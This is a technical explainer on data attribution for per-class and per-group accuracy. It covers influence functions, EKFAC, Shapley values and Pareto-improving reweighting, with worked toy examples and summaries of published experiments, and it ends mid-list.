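# Which Training Examples Help Some Classes or Groups and Harm Others: Data Attribution for Per-Class and Per-Group Accuracy

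## How one training example can help one class and harm another

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, one label from a fixed list. It learns from training examples, which are inputs that already have a label. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, point out that most work in the field has judged examples by their effect on the model's overall accuracy. But one example can raise accuracy on some kinds of input and lower it on others, and these effects may cancel out in the overall figure.

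### Accuracy by class and by group

A class is one of the labels a classifier can assign, such as "cat" or "truck". A group is a subset of the data whose examples share an attribute, or both an attribute and a label, such as old women in a set of face photographs. Developers test a model by comparing its answers with the labels in a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Overall accuracy is the share of validation examples the model gets right, and per-class accuracy is that share within one class.

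Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and it can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. The network classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% in its worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The network scored at least 99.9% on the training data in every group, so the gap was visible only on held-out data.

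A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one class or group better off and none worse off. Raising worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a Pareto improvement. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the CelebA network to reduce the loss of whichever group fared worst, and stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Average accuracy was lower, at 91.8% instead of 94.6%, which means that accuracy fell for at least one other group.

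### Six training points and one threshold

For example, a classifier might sort numbers into two classes, A and B, using a threshold halfway between the means of the two classes' training points. It assigns numbers below the threshold to A and numbers above it to B. If the training points are 0, 2 and 4 for A and 6, 8 and 10 for B, the means are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5.

The validation set has A points at 1, 3, 4.5 and 5.4, and B points at 4.8, 5.2, 7 and 9. The A point at 5.4 and the B point at 4.8 fall on the wrong side of the boundary, so accuracy is 3 of 4 for each class.

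Removing the training point at 0 raises the mean of class A to 3 and moves the threshold to 5.5. The classifier now gets class A's point at 5.4 right, which brings that class to 4 of 4, but it gets class B's point at 5.2 wrong, which lowers that class to 2 of 4. Overall accuracy stays at 6 of 8, so someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the point at 0 made no difference.

The point is a trade-off example, meaning that it helps at least one class or group and harms at least one other. It harms its own class, A, even though its label is correct, because it lies so far from the border that it pulls A's mean, and the threshold with it, away from the A points that are hard to classify.

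With real images too, a training example's label does not determine which test images it helps. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For a given test image of a 7, many of the training images that made the model's prediction worse were also 7s. In a second experiment, with photographs of dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a test fish were of dogs.

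An alternative to deleting training points is to reweight them, which makes some count more or less in the training loss. If the class A point at 4 gets a quarter of the normal weight, class A's mean falls to 1.33 and the threshold falls to 4.67. Accuracy is still 3 of 4 on class A and is now 4 of 4 on class B.

| Training data | Threshold | Class A | Class B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six points | 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
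| A point at 0 removed | 5.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| A point at 4 at quarter weight | 4.67 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

The last row is a Pareto improvement in accuracy. Deleting the point at 4 entirely would have moved the threshold too far, to 4.5, where one of A's validation points lies.

### The leave-one-out effect

A training example's leave-one-out effect is the difference it makes to a measured result, found by retraining the model without it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write this as V(D) − V(D without i), where D is the training set, i is the example and V is a performance score for which higher is better. A positive effect means that keeping the example helps. With per-class accuracy as the score, the point at 0 has an effect of 3/4 − 4/4 = −1/4 on class A and 3/4 − 2/4 = +1/4 on class B, so keeping it harms class A and helps class B.

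The definition is simple and works for any kind of model, but applying it takes a lot of computation. A training set of n examples requires n + 1 trained models, one on the full data and one for each omitted example. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, wrote unusually fast code that trains a small network on half of these images in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. Even at that speed, 50,001 runs would take nearly ten days. The method is infeasible for large language models, because a single training run strains most organisations' budgets.

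Randomness in training increases the number of models needed to measure an example's effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can yield two different models, because a neural network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order. They argue for studying how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data, since an example can change that distribution drastically without changing its mean. For the mean alone, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) state in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that estimating one example's effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes four times as many. Per-class effects are noisier than overall ones because each class has only a fraction of the validation set to average over.

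### The influence function, step by step

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning.

Training looks for parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. With n training examples the quantity to minimise is

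(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

The first step is to reweight one example slightly. Give z an extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, nothing changes. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z. Since ε can vary continuously, we can use calculus to work out the effect of changing it slightly.

The second step is to find how the fitted parameters move, which requires the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(z, θ), has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the average training gradient changes as each parameter moves, so it describes curvature. A small push moves the parameters less in directions of high curvature, where the rest of the training data constrain them more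 tightly.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small move would lower the loss further. That holds before the reweighting and again after it. Suppose the parameters have moved by Δ. The average training gradient, which used to be zero, is now about HΔ, and the extra term contributes about ε∇L(z, θ). The two must cancel:

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated shift when z leaves the training set, Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

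The third step carries this shift over to a validation example v. Its loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

change in loss on v ≈ (1/n) ∇L(v, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

If the result is positive, removing z raises the loss on v, and z was helping.

We can check the formula by hand on the midpoint classifier, whose parameters are the two class means. These minimise half the squared distance from each training point to the mean of its class. For the A point at 0, the gradient with respect to A's mean is 2. The matching entry of the Hessian is 1/2, because three of the six training points belong to A. The formula therefore predicts that removing the point raises A's mean by (1/6) × 2 × 2 = 0.67. The true rise is 1, so the prediction has the right direction but is a third too small. The error arises because the formula divides by the number of points in the class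 instead of one fewer, a difference that hardly matters with 3,000 points.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the validation gradient through repeated multiplications that each take little compute. They store the result and then need only one dot product per training example. Later, in *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the stored gradients and scored 3.8 million training examples for a language model with 70 billion parameters.

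The estimates match real retraining more closely for some models than for others. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss were almost identical. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, they found a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential training points. That correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) observe in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the points form two clusters, and that the trend appears between the clusters, with little correlation within either.

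Influence functions also have a theoretical weakness, because their derivation assumes a true minimum with upward curvature in every direction, and neural networks usually have neither. The usual fix adds a small constant to the curvature. This makes H invertible but, according to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, moves the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. They tested influence scores on small language models by removing all sentences with a known property, such as a grammatical construction, and retraining. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by deriving them from a distributional account that does not need the restrictive curvature assumption. When editing a training set, it is sensible to use the scores to find candidate examples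 and retraining to test their effect.

### One score for each class

Adding up the third-step formula over the whole validation set gives an example's estimated effect on overall loss. Nahin and colleagues restrict the sum to the validation examples of one class. For class k, and leaving out the constant 1/n, which changes neither signs nor rankings, the score is

Pₖ(z) = Σ ∇L(v, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), summed over validation examples v in class k.

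Doing this for every class produces the influence vector of z, which lists its estimated effect on each class. An example helps every class if all entries are positive, harms every class if all are negative, and is a trade-off example, helping some classes and harming others, if the signs are mixed. The same formula gives a score for a group when summed over the group's members instead of a class's.

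The extra detail adds little computation. Because gradients add, one can sum the validation gradients within each class first and then do the slow step with H⁻¹ once per class, which means ten times for CIFAR-10, however large the validation set. Nahin and colleagues tested on images and text whether the entries predict how retraining affects each class.

For the midpoint classifier, let the validation loss of a point be log(1 + eᵈ), where d is the point's distance from the threshold, positive on the wrong side and negative on the correct side. When we average the influences on this loss within each class and restore the factor 1/n, the training point at 0 has the influence vector (−0.093, +0.095). Its effect on the average loss over all eight validation points is only +0.001, so a single overall score would make this example look irrelevant.

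Averaging within a class, as here, matters when classes differ in size, because a sum grows with the number of validation examples. *Towards Dys-XAI* (2026) averages this way for a classifier that grades dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech, into four levels of severity. It computes each training recording's average influence on the test recordings at each level. It then averages these scores across training recordings with the same label, which gives a four-by-four table of how recordings at one level affect predictions at another.

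A few examples can dominate a model's predictions for a whole group, as Koh and Liang showed with hospital data. They trained a model on about 20,000 records of diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The training data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these misjudged children, they measured how much every training patient influenced the prediction. Each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted helped the prediction and the other three harmed it. All four had correct labels, and the error came from the disproportionate share of readmissions among them.

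Papers use opposite signs for influence scores. Here a positive score means that keeping the example helps, as it does for Nahin and colleagues, Hammoudeh and Lowd, and Mucsányi and colleagues. Koh and Liang's original definition measures the change in loss when an example gains weight, so a positive score means harm, and they add a minus sign to list the most helpful images. Someone who misreads the sign convention in a piece of code will remove the most helpful examples instead of the most harmful ones. A quick test is to compute an example's influence on its own loss. If positive means helpful and H is positive definite, as the theory assumes, that number cannot be negative.

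### A change in loss is not a change in accuracy

Influence functions use loss instead of accuracy because they require derivatives, and accuracy has no useful ones. Accuracy changes only when a validation point crosses the threshold. In the example, moving the threshold from 5 to 5.1 changes the loss of all eight validation points but not the accuracy of either class.

The two measures can therefore give different results for the same edit. The influence function predicted that removing the point at 0 would move the threshold to 5.33. At that threshold, class B's point at 5.2 would become misclassified, and class A's point at 5.4 would remain misclassified. The scores had the right signs for both classes, but an accuracy forecast based on them would have shown a loss for B and no gain for A.

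The reweighting that gave class B 4 of 4 is a Pareto improvement in accuracy but a trade-off in loss. It raises class A's loss because lowering the threshold moves it closer to the A points that the model classifies correctly and further from the one it misclassifies. For this classifier, every shift of the threshold lowers one class's loss and raises the other's, so no Pareto improvement in loss exists. Whether a change leaves no class worse off therefore depends on the measure, and a method that searches by loss may report a success or failure that doesn't match the accuracies.

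### Shapley values and datamodels

Influence functions are one of several ways to score individual training examples. Another is the Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou borrowed from game theory. It is an example's average contribution over many possible training subsets, small and large, whereas leave-one-out uses only the full set. Computing it exactly requires a number of training runs that grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so they estimate it by adding examples one at a time in random orders. An example's Shapley value for a sum of performance scores equals the sum of its values for each score, so class-wise versions can split its value into a part for each class.

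A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the choice of training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, fitted one weight per training image. Adding up the weights of the images in a training set gives the predicted margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They used the margin instead of a record of right and wrong answers because it also reflects the network's confidence. On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Averaging a training image's weights over the test images in a class or group gives that image's score for the class or group.

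## CIFAR-10 and Emotion: measuring each example's effect on every class

An influence vector is useful only if its entries predict how editing the training data affects each class. Nahin and colleagues first tested this on two artificial datasets, where they knew in advance which examples should do harm. They then tested it on four image and text benchmarks, where they could find out which examples did harm only by retraining the model.

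### Two artificial datasets

Both artificial datasets consist of blue and orange points in a plane. A logistic regression model separates the two classes with a straight line and gives each point a probability of belonging to each class.

In the first dataset each class has 300 points, and a straight line could separate them perfectly. Nahin and colleagues flipped the labels of 50 blue and 20 orange points chosen at random. The flipped points had negative scores for both classes, while most of the correctly labelled points were trade-off examples. This makes sense for a model that outputs probabilities, because a correct point near the line mostly pushes the line towards one class or the other, while a wrong label deep inside a class also makes the model less confident everywhere, which raises the loss for both classes.

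One pass did not find all the flipped labels, so Nahin and colleagues used several. In each round, they removed every point that scored negative for both classes, retrained the model and computed new scores. The flipped points furthest from the line were removed first because they had the largest effect on its position. After three rounds no flipped points remained, and accuracy had risen each time.

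The second dataset has 350 points per class and no flipped labels. The distance of the orange points from the centre varies with their angle, so no straight line can separate the classes. The influence vectors fell roughly along a straight line, and almost every point helped one class and harmed the other. The largest entries belonged to points near the boundary and to points that a straight line would inevitably misclassify.

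If every vector is a multiple of, say, (1, −1), then so is any weighted sum of them, and the formula predicts that no choice of deletions can help both classes. This limit comes from the straight-line model as well as the data, and a classifier with a curved boundary might do better on both classes.

These conditions are easy for an influence function because logistic regression has a single minimum, as the derivation assumes, and randomly flipped labels are easier to detect than the systematic mistakes human labellers make.

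### EKFAC: approximating the curvature of a network

For the benchmarks, Nahin and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar dataset with cleaner photographs. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify texts from Emotion (short messages labelled with one of six emotions) and AG News (news items on four topics). They approximated the Hessian H with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EKFAC).

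*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes how EKFAC works. EKFAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum, so adding the usual small constant makes it invertible. EKFAC then handles each layer separately, ignoring how a change in one layer's weights alters the gradients in another.

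EKFAC simplifies the curvature most within each layer. A weight's gradient is the product of the input it receives and the gradient at the output it feeds, so EKFAC approximates the layer's curvature by combining two much smaller tables, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full curvature table would have about 69 billion entries. The two small tables have 262,144 entries each.

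An older method, K-FAC, assumes that the curvature in each direction is also a product of two numbers, one from each table. EKFAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one from the training data. Inverting the result then takes one division per direction.

According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the repeated-multiplication method that Koh and Liang used often needs thousands of iterations to be accurate. It also has to start again for every new validation gradient, whereas EKFAC fits its tables once and can reuse them for every class.

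EKFAC makes the formula practical to compute but doesn't remove the doubts about applying it to neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the formula is valid at any strict local minimum, not only for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, as is commonly believed. It predicts how that minimum will move, but a network retrained from a new random start may end up in a different one. An experiment that compares influence scores with full retraining therefore tests for agreement that the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

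### Removing examples and retraining

Nahin and colleagues ran this comparison for every class in each of the four datasets. They removed the top 10% of helpful examples for a class, retrained the model and recorded the change in accuracy on every class. They did the same with the top 10% of harmful examples. The predicted effect of a removal on a class was the sum of the removed examples' scores for that class.

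Removing examples with positive scores consistently lowered accuracy on the targeted class, and removing examples with negative scores consistently raised it. The effects on the other classes were more mixed.

Nahin and colleagues then pooled targeted and untargeted classes and compared predicted with actual changes using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how similarly two lists are ranked. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Removing helpful examples lowers accuracy, so the raw coefficients are negative. They summarise the magnitudes as above 0.8. AG News was less uniform, with 0.75 for removing helpful examples and 0.92 for removing harmful ones.

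A high pooled correlation might come mostly from the targeted classes, since these have the most extreme predictions by design. How much they could contribute depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, each type of removal yields 100 pairs of predicted and actual changes, and only ten of them concern a targeted class. If those ten had the largest predicted and actual changes, in the same order, and the other 90 pairs were unrelated, the pooled correlation would be about 0.27. The table gives the same calculation for the other datasets, along with the correlation needed among the untargeted classes for the pooled correlation to reach 0.8.

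| Number of classes | Pairs in total | Pairs for targeted classes | Correlation from targeted classes alone | Needed among the rest for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10, STL-10) | 100 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 6 (Emotion) | 36 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 4 (AG News) | 16 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

So on CIFAR-10 the targeted classes alone cannot account for the result, and the scores must also have ranked many of the effects on other classes correctly. The evidence from AG News is weaker because, under the same assumptions, its figure of 0.75 implies a correlation of only about 0.4 among the untargeted classes.

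However, the effects on other classes may have a simpler explanation than influence. On CIFAR-10, the examples that helped a class came mainly from that class, and those that harmed it came mainly from other classes. Removing the most helpful cat images therefore leaves fewer cats in the training set, so the network will probably classify fewer images as cats. That lowers accuracy on cats and raises it on classes that the network confuses with them, a pattern that anyone could predict from the labels alone.

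One could separate the two explanations by removing random examples in the same class proportions and checking how much of the pattern remains. Nahin and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their results are good evidence that the scores point in the right direction for the targeted class, but less clear evidence that they identify the right individual images.

The Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the changes. A method that predicted every effect to be a tenth of its true size would still score 1. Size matters to anyone who wants a gain for one class to outweigh a loss for another, or to guarantee no loss.

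### Why some examples always score negative

At an exact minimum of an unregularised training loss (one with no penalty on the size of the parameters), each class's scores add up to zero over the training set, however clean the data are. A negative score therefore doesn't by itself show that an example is bad.

The proof takes one line. The score of example z for class k is gₖᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), where gₖ is the sum of the validation gradients in class k. Neither gₖ nor H depends on z, so the total over the training set is

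Σ Pₖ(zᵢ) = gₖᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0,

because the training gradients sum to zero at a minimum. Unless every example scores exactly zero for a class, some must therefore score negative.

The midpoint classifier shows this with six correctly labelled points. The table lists their influence vectors, again averaged within each class.

| Training point | Effect on class A | Effect on class B |
|---|---|---|
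| A at 0 | −0.093 | +0.095 |
| A at 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A at 4 | +0.093 | −0.095 |
| B at 6 | −0.093 | +0.095 |
| B at 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B at 10 | +0.093 | −0.095 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

Two of the six points harm class A and two others harm class B, though nothing is wrong with any of them. The points at 0 and 6 pull the threshold down, and those at 4 and 10 pull it up.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) uses the same zero-sum property to study how much dropping a small share of the data can change a statistical conclusion. In one example, a linear regression with a correct model and no faulty data points, about half of the influence scores are still negative because about half of the random errors are negative.

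The property depends on the training gradients summing to zero, which they rarely do exactly in a neural network. When they do, the accuracy of EKFAC's approximation of H doesn't matter, since any fixed matrix in its place gives the same total. Nahin and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes over the data with a small penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the summed training gradients cancel the penalty's gradient, so the scores need not sum to zero. Stopping training before the minimum also leaves a nonzero sum.

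Scores from other attribution methods add up to different totals. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) describes an idealised score that measures how much the test loss fell, in total, during the training steps that used a given example. These scores add up to the reduction in test loss over training, so their total is positive if training worked. A negative score means that the steps using the example raised the test loss on balance.

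For influence functions, zero is a poor cut-off for deleting data. If someone removes every example with a negative score for cats and retrains to a new exact minimum, the remaining examples' scores for cats again sum to zero, and some of them become negative, so someone who kept applying the cut-off could delete images almost indefinitely.

A negative score for every class is a more informative sign. The zero sums do not force any example to have one, and in the second artificial dataset almost none did. In the first dataset, the 70 flipped points had negative totals for both classes, so the correctly labelled points had to have positive totals for both.

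### Adding up scores for a set of examples

Deleting one image from 50,000 rarely has a measurable effect, so editors work with sets of examples. Nahin and colleagues give a reason to expect more from sets than from single examples. Suppose one trade-off example has the influence vector (3, −1) and another has (−1, 3). Each harms one class, but their sum is (2, 2), so giving both more weight should help both classes. Nahin and colleagues base their reweighting method on this sum.

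The sum assumes that the effect of removing two examples together equals the effects of removing each one alone, added up. The influence function makes this assumption because it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight. When the model is actually retrained, the effects may not add up this way.

Measuring an example's effect by removing it alone can fail when the training data contain a near-duplicate. Suppose a hospital's data include only two records of a rare condition, and the two are similar. Removing either one changes the model's predictions little, because the model can still learn from the other. If both are removed, the model has no examples of the condition to learn from.

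Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the exact size of this effect for linear regression. It depends on an example's leverage, h, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own label. Unusual inputs have high leverage. If a point has c identical copies in the training data, then

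effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch).

This ratio is always greater than c. For two copies of an ordinary point with a leverage of 0.05, it is 2.1, so simple addition is nearly right, but for two copies of an unusual point with a leverage of 0.45, it is 11.

The influence function is even less accurate because it also underestimates the effect of each single removal, by a factor of 1/(1 − h). For the pair with a leverage of 0.45, the true effect of removing both is ten times the sum of their influence scores. Small classes and groups are likely to contain many such unusual points, so the errors may be largest for the people or categories that the edit is supposed to protect.

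Effects can also cancel. Hu and colleagues constructed cases in which two points each had a large effect in the same direction, but removing both had less effect than removing just one. In such cases, adding the leave-one-out effects would overestimate the effect of removing both, even if each effect were measured exactly.

They found that updating the scores after each removal partly solves the problem, because the new scores account for the examples already removed. This worked better than one fixed ranking in their experiments on regression, classification and neural networks, though it requires more computation. The three rounds of cleaning on the first artificial dataset used the same idea in larger steps.

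### How far sums go wrong on real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, had earlier measured how well summed influence works for large sets of training points. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 sets of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data.

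To make the task hard, they chose some sets of points with similar features or similar gradients, some from one class, and some with the most positive or negative influence on a test example. They then retrained without each set.

The predicted and actual effects ranked similarly, with Spearman correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. But the predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small. For test loss, the predictions were too small only for sets whose removal raised the loss. They therefore did not give a lower bound on the benefit of removing harmful sets, which are the ones someone cleaning a dataset wants to remove.

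Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the curvature. Removing a large set of training examples also changes H, but the influence function still uses the old H. Recomputing H without the removed examples and taking a single corrective step gave estimates close to the results of full retraining on most of their datasets. But this requires inverting a new matrix for every candidate set, which removes most of the advantage over retraining.

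Koh and colleagues also proved that summed influence is not guaranteed to rank sets well. On synthetic data, they found sets for which summed influence and the corrected estimate had opposite signs. Even when they removed only copies of single points, they could arrange the data so that the two measures had a low correlation. Real datasets apparently have some property that makes summed influence rank sets well, but they left open what it is and whether it extends to neural networks.

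In two of their case studies, a whole set of training examples helped one category and harmed another. In the first, the task was to decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease. Simple rules supplied the training labels, and each rule could give only one of the two labels. Removing a rule that had labelled many texts changed the balance between the classes, which improved test performance on one class and lowered it on the other. The same class-balance effect may explain part of the CIFAR-10 results.

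In the second case, crowdworkers wrote follow-on sentences to sentences from five genres, and a model had to judge whether the two sentences in each pair agreed, contradicted each other or did neither. Koh and colleagues computed the influence of all of each worker's examples. When a worker's examples improved performance on some genres, they lowered it on others, and the number of examples the worker wrote for a genre did not explain the difference.

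### A correction for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term to the formula for how pairs of examples act together. Let f be the result of interest, such as the average loss on held-out data. Let u(z) = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is n times the estimated movement of the parameters when z is removed, and let u(S) be the sum of these over a set S. The ordinary influence function treats f as a straight line near the current parameters. Heo and colleagues also include its curvature, C:

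change in f when S is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ u(S) + (1/2n²) u(S)ᵀ C u(S).

The first term is the sum of the scores. The second is a sum over pairs of examples, where a pair a and b contributes in proportion to u(a)ᵀ C u(b). This product is usually positive when the two examples move the parameters in similar directions. Removing two helpful near-duplicates then raises the loss by more than the estimate from their scores, and removing two harmful ones lowers it by less.

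For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues proved that the sign of the interaction between two similar inputs depends on their labels. If the labels match, the interaction is positive, meaning that the inputs are partly redundant and adding the second brings less than adding the first. If the labels differ, the interaction is negative, because the two inputs together help the model locate the boundary between the classes and so contribute more than the sum of their separate contributions. The pattern also appeared in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the average interaction was highest for pairs within one class and lowest for pairs from different classes whose images looked alike.

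They tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they built 50 sets of 400 training examples, each made up of a random example and the 399 others whose model outputs were most similar to its own. For a small dataset on concrete strength, each set had only 100 examples. They then retrained the model from scratch without each set and measured the change in average test loss.

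Ordinary summed influence ranked the sets well on handwritten digits but had a correlation near zero in the harder cases. The corrected formula had the highest correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67. Simple addition works worst on sets of similar examples, so these results are compatible with the high correlations in Nahin and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments removed the examples with the most extreme scores for a class, whose effects are large and easier to rank.

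Ignoring interactions can leave whole classes out of the selected training data. In another experiment, Heo and colleagues used influence to select 500 to 5,000 training images from a pool of 5,000 handwritten digits. When they selected few images, those with the highest individual scores came from only a few of the ten digits, and models trained on them did worse than models trained on randomly chosen images. With the interaction term, the selection covered the classes about as evenly as random choice, and the models had a lower test loss.

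The same thing happened on a larger scale with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 training examples for each of seven tasks. Models trained on the examples with the highest individual scores averaged 57.3 points across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selections and 66.9 for selections that accounted for interactions between examples. Accounting for interactions added almost no computing time, because most of that time goes to calculating gradients that both methods need.

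The new term corrects for only one of the two sources of error, the curvature of f. It still uses the old H to estimate how far the parameters move, which Koh and colleagues had found to be the main problem. In Hu and colleagues' regression example, the prediction f is linear in the parameters, so C is zero and the correction changes nothing. Heo and colleagues also tried an earlier method that corrects the estimated movement of the parameters, but its results were unstable, and combining it with their own term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

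The formula works for any smooth f, so one could apply it to each class's validation loss to get a corrected influence vector for a whole set of examples. The retraining tests measured only average test loss, not per-class loss.

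## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: reweighting examples to raise weak classes

The influence vectors of two trade-off examples, such as (+3, −1) and (−1, +2), can add up to a gain for both classes, in this case (+2, +1). Building on this, Nahin and colleagues propose a test for whether all classes can still improve at once, and a method called Pareto-LP-GA that searches for example weights to achieve that improvement.

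### The test for two classes

Let wᵢ be the change in the weight of training example i, positive for an increase and negative for a reduction. The predicted effect on class k is

w₁Pₖ(z₁) + w₂Pₖ(z₂) + … + wₙPₖ(zₙ).

This is a first-order prediction, meaning that it treats effects as proportional to the changes in weight.

For two classes, each training example has an influence vector (x, y), where x is its effect on one class and y is its effect on the other. Nahin and colleagues check whether these vectors lie near the line y = −x. If they all lie on that line, no reweighting can help both classes.

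No joint gain is possible when all the vectors lie on a line through the origin with a negative slope, even if that slope is not −1. For example, the vectors (1, −2), (−2, 4) and (0.5, −1) all lie on the line y = −2x. Any weighted sum of them also lies on that line, so a gain of 1 for the first class always comes with a loss of 2 for the second.

If the line has a positive slope, each example helps both classes or harms both, so improving both is easy. If the vectors don't all lie on one line, some combination of two that lie on different lines can produce any pair of effects.

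The slope also depends on the number of validation examples in each class, because the scores are sums over those examples. Doubling the number in the second class would roughly double its scores and turn y = −x into y = −2x. The answer shouldn't change, though, because the classifier and its training data would be the same.

We can expect a slope near −1 in some cases. An example's scores, summed over the classes, give its effect on the total validation loss, which is the total validation gradient multiplied by H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). A fully trained model has a total training gradient of zero. If the validation data are so similar to the training data that their total gradient is also zero, the entries of every influence vector sum to zero, and with two classes the vectors lie exactly on y = −x.

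Reweighting can therefore lower the loss on every class at once only if the training and validation data differ, as with the flipped labels in the first artificial dataset, or if the model has not finished training. If it has not finished, more ordinary training may help every class without any reweighting.

### The test for more classes

With more than two classes, no joint gain remains if there are non-negative class weights c₁, …, c_K, not all zero, for which every training example satisfies

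c₁P₁(z) + c₂P₂(z) + … + c_K P_K(z) = 0.

For the line y = −2x, the class weights are 2 and 1. If such weights exist, the predicted effects of any reweighting also have a weighted sum of zero, so they cannot all be positive. Conversely, if no such weights exist, some reweighting has a positive predicted effect on every class. This follows from Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of linear inequalities.

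Multi-objective optimisation uses the same condition. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a solution Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives an example with one parameter and the objectives ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². At θ = ½ neither objective is at its minimum, but the gradients are ½ and −½, so their average is zero. Moving θ slightly in either direction lowers one objective and raises the other.

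To apply this to training data, one can list each class's scores, one per training example. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, this list is the gradient of the class's validation loss with respect to the example weights.

Hu, Ho and Yu also measure how far a solution is from being Pareto stationary by the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For the two examples with vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 2), the first class's scores are (3, −1) and the second class's are (−1, 2). The shortest average gives the first class's scores a weight of 0.4 and the second's a weight of 0.6. It equals (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

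These two numbers also work as changes to the example weights. The predicted effect is 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1 on the first class and −0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1 on the second. No other changes of the same total length have a predicted gain above 1 for both classes. So one calculation shows whether a joint gain exists, how large it is and which weights produce it. For ten classes, it needs only a ten-by-ten table of dot products between the classes' lists, however many training examples there are.

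The condition has some limits:

- **A free gain for one class.** If every influence vector has the form (t, 0), the class weights 0 and 1 satisfy the condition. The classes cannot both gain, but the first can gain while the second stays the same, which is a Pareto improvement. To rule out Pareto improvements too, all the class weights must be positive.
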